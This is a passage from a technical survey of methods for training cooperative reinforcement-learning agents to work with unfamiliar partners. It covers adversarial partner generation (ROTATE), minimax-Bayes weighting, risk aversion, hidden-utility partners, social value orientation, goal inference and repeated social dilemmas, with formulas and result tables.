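| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the ego agent plays A with probability q, its regret is 0 with X and 1 − q with Y. A partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y, although no ego agent can earn more than 1 with Y.

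ROTATE's remedy is to reward the partner for being able to do well with somebody. It adds the partner's return with its own best response, multiplied by a competence weight λ:

regret(e, p) + λ × J(BR(p), p)

In the example, X now scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − q + λ, so the partner chooses X whenever the weight λ is above 0.25.

The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. Let R_max be the highest return that any partner can reach with its best response, and R_min the lowest return that any partner can inflict on the current ego agent. The most competent partner possible scores at least λR_max, because regret is never negative, and the partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much. Its regret can be no larger than J(BR(p), p) − R_min. Putting these together gives

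J(BR(p), p) ≥ (λR_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

If attainable returns run from 0 to 100, a weight of 1 guarantees that the partner can reach 50 with its best response, and a weight of 3 guarantees 75. These guarantees assume that training finds the partner that exactly maximises the objective, but deep reinforcement learning may not find it.

A partner can satisfy this bound and still ruin the game in situations that never arise when it plays with its best response. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The chef's best response keeps its distance and earns a high return. An ego agent that comes too close even once earns nothing more in that episode, whatever it does next.

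ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from situations that arise during play as well as from the start. Half of the regret term comes from situations the partner reaches with the ego agent, and half from those it reaches with its best response. The two kinds of situation have separate competence weights, λ₁ and λ₂. To collect the data, the program lets the partner play with the ego agent for a random number of steps, then replaces the ego agent with the best response. The partner earns more reward if the team can still do well from there. A similar guarantee holds, but as an average over the situations met in training. Setting both weights to 1 again guarantees 50, and setting both to 3 guarantees 75.

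ROTATE's condition and the one in Rational Policy Gradient exclude different partners. A rational partner may still sabotage the ego agent in situations that never arise with its chosen e′. A competent partner need not be optimal with any agent, so ROTATE can generate somewhat clumsy partners. If the ego agent gets a low return but another agent could have done well from the same point, ROTATE doesn't count this as sabotage, because the ego agent has a convention to learn.

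Wang and colleagues tested the difference in a five-step game. Two players earn 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise, and either can choose a third action that ends the game with a penalty of 1. Partners trained to maximise regret measured only from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With a competence weight of 5, the average probability of ending the game was still 0.21. When regret and competence were measured throughout play, a weight of 3 on the situations reached with the ego agent was enough to reduce that probability to 0.

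### How well ROTATE's agents did

The main experiments covered Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 held-out partners per task and the same amount of training for every method. The table gives the percentage of food collected in foraging and the mean return in the kitchens. Minimax Return follows ROTATE's procedure but trains each partner only to minimise the ego agent's return.

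| | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | **89.5** | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | **175.1** | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | **258.6** |
| Counter Circuit | **83.2** | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | **115.5** | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | **107.0** | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

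How much sabotage harms training depends on how much power the partner has over the outcome. Minimax Return, which trains an agent with partners that sabotage it, came last in foraging and Forced Coordination, where an agent can't score without its partner. It came first in Asymmetric Advantages, because each cook there can make soup alone and an adversary can't stop the ego agent.

ROTATE's lead over the best alternative is large in Cramped Room and small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In those last two kitchens, the data do not clearly show that a ROTATE run is more likely than not to beat a CoMeDi run with a given partner. CoMeDi's good results there came mostly from one kind of partner, though, while ROTATE's were more even across partners. ROTATE still did badly with some partners. Its lowest share of the best possible return was 0.79 in foraging, but it was no higher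 than 0.56 in any kitchen and fell to 0.34 in Cramped Room.

CoMeDi's strong results here also qualify the criticism by Lauffer and colleagues, because a method whose partners sometimes sabotage each other can still produce a good ego agent, at least in these games.

When paired with models cloned from human play, ROTATE scored between 0.61 and 0.87 of what those models earned when paired with themselves. CoMeDi did about as well in four kitchens but scored only 0.43 in Asymmetric Advantages, where ROTATE scored 0.70. Wang and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

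Several ablations, in which the experimenters removed or replaced one part of the method, help to show what matters:

- Without the store of earlier partners, returns fell on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. An ego agent that trains only with the latest partner can forget how to deal with previous ones, and may end up switching back and forth between conventions.
- With regret measured only from the start of the episode and no competence weight, returns also fell on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Restoring the weight narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks. In these benchmarks, then, much of the benefit came from requiring competence at all, and measuring it throughout play mattered less than it did in the five-step game.
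- With CoMeDi's mixed play in place of ROTATE's way of starting from the ego agent's own situations, returns were lower everywhere but Asymmetric Advantages.
- Raising the competence weights generally made the generated partners easier to work with, but not always better to learn from. Moderate weights gave the best results with held-out partners in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, and high weights did so on the other three tasks.

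Wang and colleagues also examined the partners' behaviour. In Counter Circuit they identified seven conventions, such as passing onions across the central counter or always travelling clockwise, and saw no blocking or hoarding. To test whether partners cooperated only after a secret signal, they replaced some of each best response's actions with random ones. Such a partner should suddenly stop cooperating at some point, but the mean return declined gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 128.4 with 30% and 102.3 with 50%. In foraging, 2 of the 30 partners ended up doing nothing, so the competence requirement doesn't always work.

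### Return or regret?

An agent's estimated regret with a partner is only as accurate as the estimate of what a best response would earn. Wang and colleagues trained new best responses to five of their Counter Circuit partners, with twice the training. The new best responses earned 0.9 more on average, but for individual partners the difference ranged from 29.1 less to 23.4 more. Regret in this kitchen typically peaked at 25 to 50, so errors of this size could affect which weaknesses the method finds. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round, which is impossible with a true best response. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to too little training in each round.

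Using the return directly avoids the problem, provided that something else prevents sabotage. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent with a fixed population and let an adversary choose only how often each partner appears. Since the adversary can't create partners, it can't create a saboteur. The method looks for the ego agent e that solves

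max over e of min over β of Σᵢ β(pᵢ) J(e, pᵢ)

where β(pᵢ) is the probability of meeting partner pᵢ. This is called a minimax-Bayes approach because β acts as a prior belief about partners, and the agent prepares for the least favourable one. Training starts with all partners equally likely. At each step, the adversary shifts probability towards partners with whom the agent earns little, while the agent learns to earn more under the current probabilities. In the regret version, the probability shifts towards partners with whom the agent has most regret.

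An agent that solves the problem has the best worst-case return possible with that population, and it does at least as well if the real mix of partners differs from β. A weaker guarantee covers new partners who resemble the training partners. If each new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the worst-case return may drop by up to εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward in a step. With ε = 0.5, this drop exceeds the largest possible return, Tr, in any game of more than four steps.

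Villin and colleagues first tested the approach in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Training for worst-case return produced an agent that opened with defection, because the least favourable partner always defected. The agent met almost no cooperative partners in training and never learned how to respond to them. Its worst return of 3 was the highest of any method. However, two copies of it would earn only 3 each, compared with 12 each for mutual cooperation, and this loss of 9 was also its maximum regret. The agent trained for regret had a worst return of 2.26 and a maximum regret of 3.79. The return-trained agent nevertheless had the higher mean return with 512 held-out partners, at 8.34 compared with 7.96.

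The other experiments used a game about cooking tomato soup, with two kitchens. The training population had ten partners that differed in how much they valued other players' rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. The held-out partners came from a second population built the same way and from Melting Pot, a published set of test scenarios.

| | Mean return | Worst return | Maximum regret | Mean return, Melting Pot | Worst return, Melting Pot | Maximum regret, Melting Pot |
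|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for worst-case return | **195.7** | **66.0** | 266.4 | **273.8** | **224.9** | **118.0** |
| Trained for maximum regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | **248.2** | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| All partners equally likely | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

Training for return also gave a higher mean return with the training partners than training for regret (266.9 versus 232.0). In Melting Pot, it gave a lower maximum regret as well, which Villin and colleagues suggest may be due to inaccurate best responses. Both methods had a higher mean return with the training partners than training with equal probabilities, although equal probabilities are meant to maximise that quantity. This is probably because shifting training towards difficult partners works as a curriculum and speeds up learning. The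 results for regret are quite uncertain because each method was run only three times.

Differences in the adversaries' powers explain why these results seem to conflict with ROTATE's, in which minimising return was often disastrous. An adversary that can invent any partner needs regret or a similar restriction to keep it from blocking the task. When it can only choose among partners who are known to be workable, return takes less computation than regret and may well work better. Villin and colleagues explicitly require that the ego agent's choice of policy make some difference to the return with every partner.

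Even with reweighting, an adversary that chooses partners by their difficulty may keep returning to those whose conventions clash, with whom some regret is unavoidable. This is partly why Wang and colleagues draw uniformly from their store of partners.

Another option is to let the adversary create partners, but only plausible ones. Two 2025 papers, one by Ruhdorfer and colleagues on Unsupervised Partner Design and one by Chaudhary and colleagues, also adapt adversarial training to cooperation. Lauffer and colleagues explain that Chaudhary's group limits the adversary's search with a generative model. If such a model is trained only on cooperative play, as GAMMA's is, it is unlikely to produce a partner who stands in front of the plate dispenser.

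### Preparing for small deviations

Strategic risk aversion requires no separate adversary or population of partners. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent as if its current partner might behave somewhat worse than usual. If x is the agent's policy and y its partner's, the agent maximises

min over y′ of [U(x, y′) + (1/τ) KL(y′, y)]

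where U is the agent's expected payoff and KL(y′, y) measures how far an imagined policy y′ departs from the partner's actual one. An imaginary adversary picks y′ to hurt the agent but pays for every departure from y. When τ is close to 0, departures are so expensive that the agent plans for its partner's usual behaviour. As τ grows, it prepares for the worst its partner could do. Self-sabotage is less of a danger here because the partner's bad behaviour exists only in the agent's calculation. The partner itself keeps learning to do the task.

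Qu and colleagues focus mainly on free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. They study games where players share a reward but each is penalised for its own effort. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance d. If their efforts are a₁ and a₂, both lose ½(a₁ + a₂ − d)² for missing the target, and each also loses half the square of its own effort. Without risk aversion, each robot's average effort is d/3, so together they cover only two thirds of the distance. Risk aversion raises the average to d/(3 − τε), where τ sets how risk-averse the robots are and ε sets how random their choices are. The best effort for both is 0.4d each, which they reach when τε = 0.5. Beyond that point, extra effort leaves them worse off.

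Caution can therefore raise everyone's payoff in such games, whereas robustness usually reduces performance somewhat. Qu and colleagues also prove that free-riding shrinks as risk aversion grows in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. For any δ > 0, the two players' expected costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on ε. A free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so a risk-averse agent does some of the work itself.

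The Overcooked agents in *PopGen* that kept plating soup while nobody fetched onions had a similar weakness, since they relied on their partner to do half of the job. Qu and colleagues report that their algorithm coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than independent PPO did, which often settled into free-riding. They also found that in some games risk aversion only made agents too cautious and lowered their returns. Because the penalty keeps the imagined partner close to the current one, a moderately risk-averse agent that has only met drivers who keep left gets little preparation for one who keeps right.

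## Partners with goals of their own

Most of the training partners described so far try to earn the game's reward, even if they are clumsy or follow an awkward convention. People, like the cook who dislikes onions, often want something else as well. Researchers model such a partner by giving it its own reward function. The ego agent cannot observe this function, so it has to work out from the partner's actions which joint plans will succeed.

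### The hidden-utility game

Yu, Gao and colleagues, who introduced Hidden-Utility Self-Play in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe a game with two reward functions. The ego agent e maximises the task reward R_t, and the partner p maximises a hidden reward R_w that only the partner can observe. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on by changing its own policy alone:

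J(e, p | R_t) ≥ J(e′, p | R_t) for every policy e′

J(e, p | R_w) ≥ J(e, p′ | R_w) for every policy p′

Here J(e, p | R) is the return of the pair when R supplies the rewards.

The ego agent is rewarded only for the task, so it accommodates its partner only when doing so earns more reward. Accommodating the cook who uses only tomatoes does earn more, because a soup of mixed ingredients is worthless. Fictitious Co-Play failed with this cook because all of its training partners had learned to make only onion soup, which takes fewer moves in that kitchen.

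The paper's Lemma 5.1 states that for any policy π that chooses actions from the current state, there is a hidden reward function under which the game has an equilibrium where the partner plays π. The proof treats the ego agent's best response to π as part of the environment, then constructs a reward that makes π optimal. Each player also gets a bonus for unpredictability, weighted by α, so that a partner can have a reason to act at random. In a one-step game, a car that goes left 80% of the time must have a reward for going left that is α ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39α, higher than its reward for going right. Without the bonus, the lemma would be true but uninformative, because every policy would be a best response for a partner whose reward is always 0.

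The lemma covers only partners that are "non-adaptive and consistent". It doesn't cover a car that copies the side the ego agent took last time, unless the state includes that information. It also doesn't cover a person who adjusts to the agent's habits, as people did in the experiments of Carroll and colleagues. Nor does it identify the hidden rewards real people have. Another theorem shows that training with some distribution of hidden rewards would bring an ego agent's average return with people within any chosen margin of the best possible, but designers still have to guess that distribution.

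### Building partners with preferences

Hidden-Utility Self-Play turns this model into a training population in five steps:

1. List the events that a partner might care about, such as picking up a dish or delivering a soup, and define the hidden reward as R_w = φ·w, the weighted sum of events that *ZSC-Eval* adds to the ordinary reward.
2. Draw the weights w at random from preset values. For each draw, train a partner that maximises R_w together with another agent that maximises R_t.
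3. Discard partners that behave too much like others. In the experiments, this reduced 36 partners to 18.
4. Add 18 partners from Maximum Entropy Population, which maximise the ordinary task reward.
5. Train the ego agent to maximise the task reward with partners drawn at random from these 36.

The filter in step 3 compares event counts. If Cₖ(i) is the average number of times event k happens when partner i plays with the agent it trained with, the diversity of a set S is

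Σ over i, j in S of Σₖ cₖ |Cₖ(i) − Cₖ(j)|

where cₖ adjusts for how common each event is. The program starts with one random partner and repeatedly adds whichever candidate raises the total most. The measure can favour near-duplicates at the extremes. Four partners that pick up 0, 0, 10 and 10 onions have differences that add up to 40, counting each pair once, but partners that pick up 0, 3, 7 and 10 reach only 34. The determinant in *ZSC-Eval* avoids this.

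Without filtering, the population grew to 54, but the ego agent scored clearly lower in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Leaving out the Maximum Entropy partners lowered scores in Counter Circuit, so partners with unusual preferences did not replace ordinary ones. Such varied partners also made training less stable, and it broke down in three of five kitchens when data came from only 50 or 100 games at a time, so Yu, Gao and colleagues used 300.

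### Results with scripted partners and people

The experiments used three standard kitchens and two new ones, Distant Tomato and Many Orders, where players can cook with either onions or tomatoes. When paired with models cloned from human play, the method led slightly in Asymmetric Advantages and roughly tied with the best alternative in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Yu, Gao and colleagues then scripted partners with stronger habits by hand, making sure none was identical to a training partner. The table gives mean returns for five of the ten combinations of kitchen and scripted partner.

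| Kitchen and partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy Population | TrajeDi | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, only adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | **277.9** |
| Distant Tomato, adds tomatoes and delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | **234.6** |
| Counter Circuit, leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | **107.5** |
| Coordination Ring, leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | **124.0** | 116.9 | 121.2 |
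| Many Orders, adds tomatoes and delivers | **329.1** | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play led by more than 5 points in seven of the ten combinations and came within 5 points of the best alternative in the other three. Its advantage was largest in Distant Tomato, where the partner's preference ruined the plan the other agents had learned.

Sixty people, divided among the five kitchens, then played with the agents. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and later tried to score as highly as possible. Yu, Gao and colleagues treat the participants' opinions as the main measure, because people who follow a preference may give up reward, which would hide differences between agents. Participants preferred the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent by a clear margin. In Distant Tomato, it averaged 1.41 instances of adding a tomato to a pot that already held tomatoes,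 which the other agents never did. Despite this flexibility, it scored nearly as well as Fictitious Co-Play with people who preferred onions, averaging 340.3 against 343.7.

Modelled preferences may not explain the whole advantage. In Many Orders, the agent averaged 382.5 with people while the best alternative averaged 323.5, mainly because it used a middle pot that the others neglected. Partners with odd preferences also create many odd situations, which may be enough to remedy the poor coverage of states that Gessler and colleagues describe. *Albatross*, the method in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), doesn't model preferences. It trains with partners that make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It matched or beat Hidden-Utility Self-Play with the same kinds of scripted partner in most settings.

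The method also requires designers to know the task well enough to write the list of events, and a partner can't have preferences about anything the list leaves out. For example, if no event records which way a cook walks around the kitchen, no choice of weights can directly reward walking clockwise.

### Caring about other players' rewards

A partner may also care about how much the other players earn. Psychologists call a person's preferred balance between their own outcomes and those of others Social Value Orientation. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, express it as an angle θ that mixes an agent's own reward r with the average reward r̄ of the others:

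effective reward = r cos θ + r̄ sin θ

At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weights itself and the others equally, and at 90° it considers only the others. A negative angle makes it competitive, since it gains when others lose.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. A selfish player facing a cooperator therefore prefers to defect, earning 5 instead of 3. At 45°, cooperating is worth (3 + 3) × 0.71 = 4.2 and defecting is worth (5 + 0) × 0.71 = 3.5, so the player cooperates.

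In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) use the angle as a target instead. Each agent receives its own reward minus a penalty that grows with the gap between its target angle and the actual angle, arctan(r̄/r). They trained populations of 30 agents on two apple-collecting games, each played by five agents at a time. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never regrows once players empty it. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clean a river. Agents with higher target angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and cleaned more of the river.

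In some populations every agent had the same angle, and in others the angles came from a normal distribution. The table shows the group's total return and its equality, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Angles in the population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
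| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |

Uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but a few agents took most of the apples while the rest supported them. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, which were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones in both HarvestPatch (27.8 versus 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 versus 4.2).

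The paper interprets the higher medians as a sign that agents from mixed populations had learned more general policies. The experiment is not enough to show this, because agents played only with members of their own population, never with held-out partners. The effect of variety is also hard to separate from that of generosity, because the best mixed populations averaged 75° and no uniform population had that angle. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared at the same average angle only at 45°, where the differences were small relative to the variation between populations. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of angles was associated with slightly higher medians when the average angle was high (p = .030 for the interaction), but the corresponding result in Cleanup was not significant.

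### When varied orientations did not help

Madhushani and colleagues tested with held-out partners. They trained four partners with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in each of three two-player games, and added a fifth at 90° for Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game. They then froze these partners and trained a selfish ego agent with them. The held-out partners came from Melting Pot and included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and players that respond to a defection by defecting. In each test, the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0.

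| Training partners | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied orientations | **0.876** | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Varied orientations, with earlier checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| All selfish | 0.856 | **0.745** | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| All selfish, with earlier checkpoints | 0.847 | 0.723 | **0.783** | **0.846** |

Training with partners of varied orientations ranked first only in Stag Hunt. Its lead there was 0.02, which is weak evidence from three training runs. In that game, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, defecting always gives 2, and cooperating alone gives 0. Selfish partners learned to defect, so an ego agent trained with them always defected. An ego agent trained with the varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

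In Chicken, the best reply is to defect against a partner that usually cooperates and to cooperate with one that usually defects. The ego agent learned this from the varied partners, but it defected too often against partners that mixed the two actions more evenly. With a partner that cooperates 40% of the time, cooperating earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2. Most of the held-out partners leaned towards defection, so this error substantially reduced the agent's payoff.

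In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four training partners learned to cooperate or defect unconditionally, and a selfish agent does best with any such partner by always defecting. The ego agent therefore never learned to maintain cooperation with a partner that retaliates. The chosen angles may explain the lack of retaliation in training. In a single round with these payoffs, an agent below 14° earns more effective reward by defecting whatever the other player does, and an agent above 34° earns more by cooperating. All four angles lie outside the range between these thresholds. Even inside it, an agent does best to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, the reverse of reciprocity, so a wider choice of angles would not obviously have helped. It is less clear why the ego agents trained with selfish partners scored higher, since they also defected against everyone, and Madhushani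 and colleagues leave this open.

### When working alone is the right answer

Partners with preferences and orientations still share enough of a task to make cooperation worthwhile. Sometimes the ego agent does better to leave its partner alone. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study this choice with a set of possible goals, each of which rewards some agents but not others. They define the goals worth pursuing as

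G* = G_ego ∩ (G_partners ∪ G_solo)

G_ego contains the goals that reward the ego agent, G_partners those that reward at least one partner, and G_solo those that one agent can achieve alone. If the ego agent and its partners share no goals, the ego agent can pursue only solo goals. Otherwise, it should prefer a shared goal that needs cooperation, since Taylor-Davies and colleagues assume that such goals always give higher rewards.

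In their version of a game called cooperative reaching, two agents must stand on the same corner of a grid to earn a reward. Each corner is worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others, while a tile in the centre gives 0.2 to an agent that reaches it alone. An agent cannot move again after reaching any of these tiles, so it should choose a corner only if the probability that its partner will join it there is above 0.2. The other game is Level-Based Foraging with apples, oranges and plums. Each agent earns rewards only for certain fruits, and some fruits take two agents to collect.

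Their method, GRILL, separates the choice of goal from the actions that achieve it. How to collect an apple is the same for every agent, but whether to collect one depends on what both agents want. Training has two stages:

1. Collect examples of other agents pursuing goals. A network sorts the examples into groups without being told the goals, and learns to imitate the actions in each group.
2. Use reinforcement learning to choose which of these learned behaviours to follow in each situation.

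A variant, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's actions. The baselines were PPO, which does not model the partner; LIAM, which predicts the partner's observations and actions; and OMG, which infers the partner's next subgoal.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues report that both versions of GRILL outperformed the baselines in both games, whether the agents shared all, some or none of their goals. In cooperative reaching, however, the methods did about equally well when goals overlapped. The game was harder when the agents had no goals in common, and with every method, the agent sometimes went to a corner and waited for help that never came. PPO chose the correct tile less than 30% of the time. GRILL had a much larger lead in foraging, where over 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. Its main fault was that it passed up opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the baselines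 did when goals overlapped.

Part of this lead may come from the examples in stage 1, because the baselines had to learn to collect fruit from reward alone. The partner's goals were also barely hidden in the main experiments. The ego agent saw a list with a 1 for each goal that rewarded its partner and a 0 for each that did not, plus random noise with a variance of 0.05. Rounding an entry to 0 or 1 would give the right answer about 99% of the time.

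Another foraging experiment made the goals harder to see. With the original noise, GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than GRILL. Its advantage rose to 95.2% when the noise variance was 1, and to 142.6% when the ego agent saw no list. Predicting a partner's actions is therefore far more useful when the agent has to infer goals from behaviour.

### Unfamiliar incentives and changing incentives

A partner's incentives, represented by a hidden reward w, can be new to the ego agent but constant, or they can change from w₁ to w₂ while the two are working together. An agent may handle one case and fail in the other. An agent that infers a partner's type with Bayes' rule and assumes the type is fixed can quickly recognise a partner who wants tomatoes, but take a long time to notice that the partner now wants onions. Another agent might track switches between two familiar recipes perfectly but fail when the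 partner wants an unfamiliar third one.

A partner's behaviour can change while its incentives stay the same. For example, a cook who stops fetching onions because the pot is full still wants the same soup. The table therefore separates differences in incentives from changes during an episode. Among the studies in the table, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) swaps an Overcooked partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, and *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) lets a cook switch recipes.

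| Study | Partners' incentives | Change during an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Gao and colleagues | Weights on events | None in the hidden reward |
| McKee and colleagues | Social Value Orientation, all from the agent's own population | None |
| Madhushani and colleagues | Orientation in training, set strategies in testing | Behaviour of some test partners |
| Villin and colleagues | Weights on others' rewards and on losses | None |
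| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | Goals from a fixed set | None |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | One shared reward | Partner's abilities |
| Ghose and colleagues | Choice of recipe | Recipe, once |

Other recent work also usually keeps partners fixed. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, the partner's policy is hidden but constant within each episode. *Shapley Machine* (2025) notes that researchers use different mathematical models for policies that vary between episodes and policies that shift within one. The CooT experiments come close to changing a partner's incentives, since they swap in partners with different event preferences, but the swaps happen between episodes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) rescales the payoffs of a whole dilemma, which affects every player at once.

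When one person changes their mind, some of what the ego agent has learned remains useful. The person's skills and habits are the same, and some of the work already done may suit the new goal. An agent that discards its whole record, as PACE does, loses this information. Ghose and colleagues built a robot that tries to keep the relevant part. The robot knows 30 recipes and many ways of making each, and takes turns with the cook:

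1. It tracks up to three subsets of the cook's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them.
2. If none of the subsets fits any recipe any longer, it infers that the cook has changed recipes.
3. It searches for earlier actions that fit a recipe together with the latest one, giving up the actions that appear in the fewest recipes first.
4. It looks ahead and chooses a step that would help with many of the recipes still possible. Nobody repeats a step, so this leaves the cook with steps that belong to fewer recipes and reveal more about the new goal.

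Ghose and colleagues tested the robot with simulated cooks on all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, with the cook switching recipes once per run. Some cooks also made a mistake at 10% of their steps. The researchers mainly compared their method with a Bayesian one that allows for random changes of goal but relies on recent actions and identifies a new goal only after the cook reveals it. Their method settled on the correct recipe sooner after a switch and needed fewer extra steps to finish, with or without mistakes. When the cook never switched, the two methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point.

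In a single demonstration on a physical robot, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The Bayesian method did not detect it until the final step.

The robot can detect a change only when the cook's actions stop fitting a known recipe, so a switch between similar recipes may go unnoticed for some time. Both the old and the new goal came from the list of 30, so Ghose and colleagues tested changing incentives but not unfamiliar ones. Their results don't show how the robot would respond to a cook who abandons the smoothie for a dish the robot has never seen.

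## Social dilemmas in which incentives shift or partners exploit

In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, even though all lose if everyone defects. This makes cooperation harder than with the cook who switches recipes but still wants the robot's help to finish a dish. A change in the rewards alone can lead a cooperative partner to exploit the ego agent, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally gives its partner no reason not to exploit it. Researchers therefore try to build agents that make cooperation the partner's best option.

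### How a higher temptation ends cooperation

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. In each round, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector earns T, the temptation, and the other player earns nothing. The ego agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. If the partner discounts each later round by a factor δ, its two main options are worth:

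cooperating in every round: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

defecting in every round: T + δ + δ² + … = T + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (T − 3)/(T − 1)

If T is 4, the threshold is 1/3. A partner with a discount factor of 0.4 then cooperates, because cooperation is worth 5 to it and defection about 4.67. If T rises to 5, the threshold rises to 1/2 and the same partner defects, even though its skill and patience have not changed, because defection is now worth about 5.67. The ego agent has no harsher threat, since permanent defection already holds the partner to 1 per round, which any player can guarantee itself by defecting.

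The threshold also depends on the other payoffs. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual defection, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Raising P from 1 to 2 while T stays at 4 and R at 3 also moves the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2, because mutual defection becomes a weaker punishment. Doubling every payoff, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the threshold.

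Tit-for-tat threatens a milder punishment than permanent defection, so it deters fewer partners. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so a partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning T and 0 in turn. With T at 5 and a discount factor of 0.6, alternating is worth about 7.8, compared with 7.5 for cooperating throughout and 6.5 for defecting throughout. The threat of permanent defection would deter this partner, but under that threat one mistake can end cooperation for good. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) notes that forgiving variants of tit-for-tat can outperform the plain version because they stop a single defection from setting off a cycle of retaliation.

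Payments can restore cooperation when threats fail to. With T at 5, the partner with a discount factor of 0.4 would cooperate again if the ego agent paid it slightly more than 0.4 after each round of mutual cooperation. The ego agent would then keep almost 2.6 per round instead of 1.

Baumann uses an outside planning agent that watches the players' actions and hands out extra rewards and penalties. The planner learns which incentives to give by anticipating how the players will update their policies in response. It led players to cooperate in matrix games where they would otherwise usually have learned to defect. When Baumann switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes, cooperation continued in some games. In others it depended on continued incentives, although the amount needed fell over time.

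### Three criteria for meeting unknown partners

An ego agent rarely knows its partner's payoffs or patience, so it needs a strategy that works with several kinds of partner. Powers and Shoham (2005), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements for a learning algorithm in a repeated game:

- With any partner from a chosen target class, its average payoff should approach that of a best response to that partner.
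- With any other partner, its average payoff should come close to its safety value or exceed it. The safety value is the most it can guarantee whatever the partner does, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.
- With a copy of itself, it should earn about as much as in an efficient Nash equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without costing the other.

The table gives the long-run average payoffs of three simple strategies when T is 5. It shows why an agent needs to meet more than one of these criteria.

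| Ego agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
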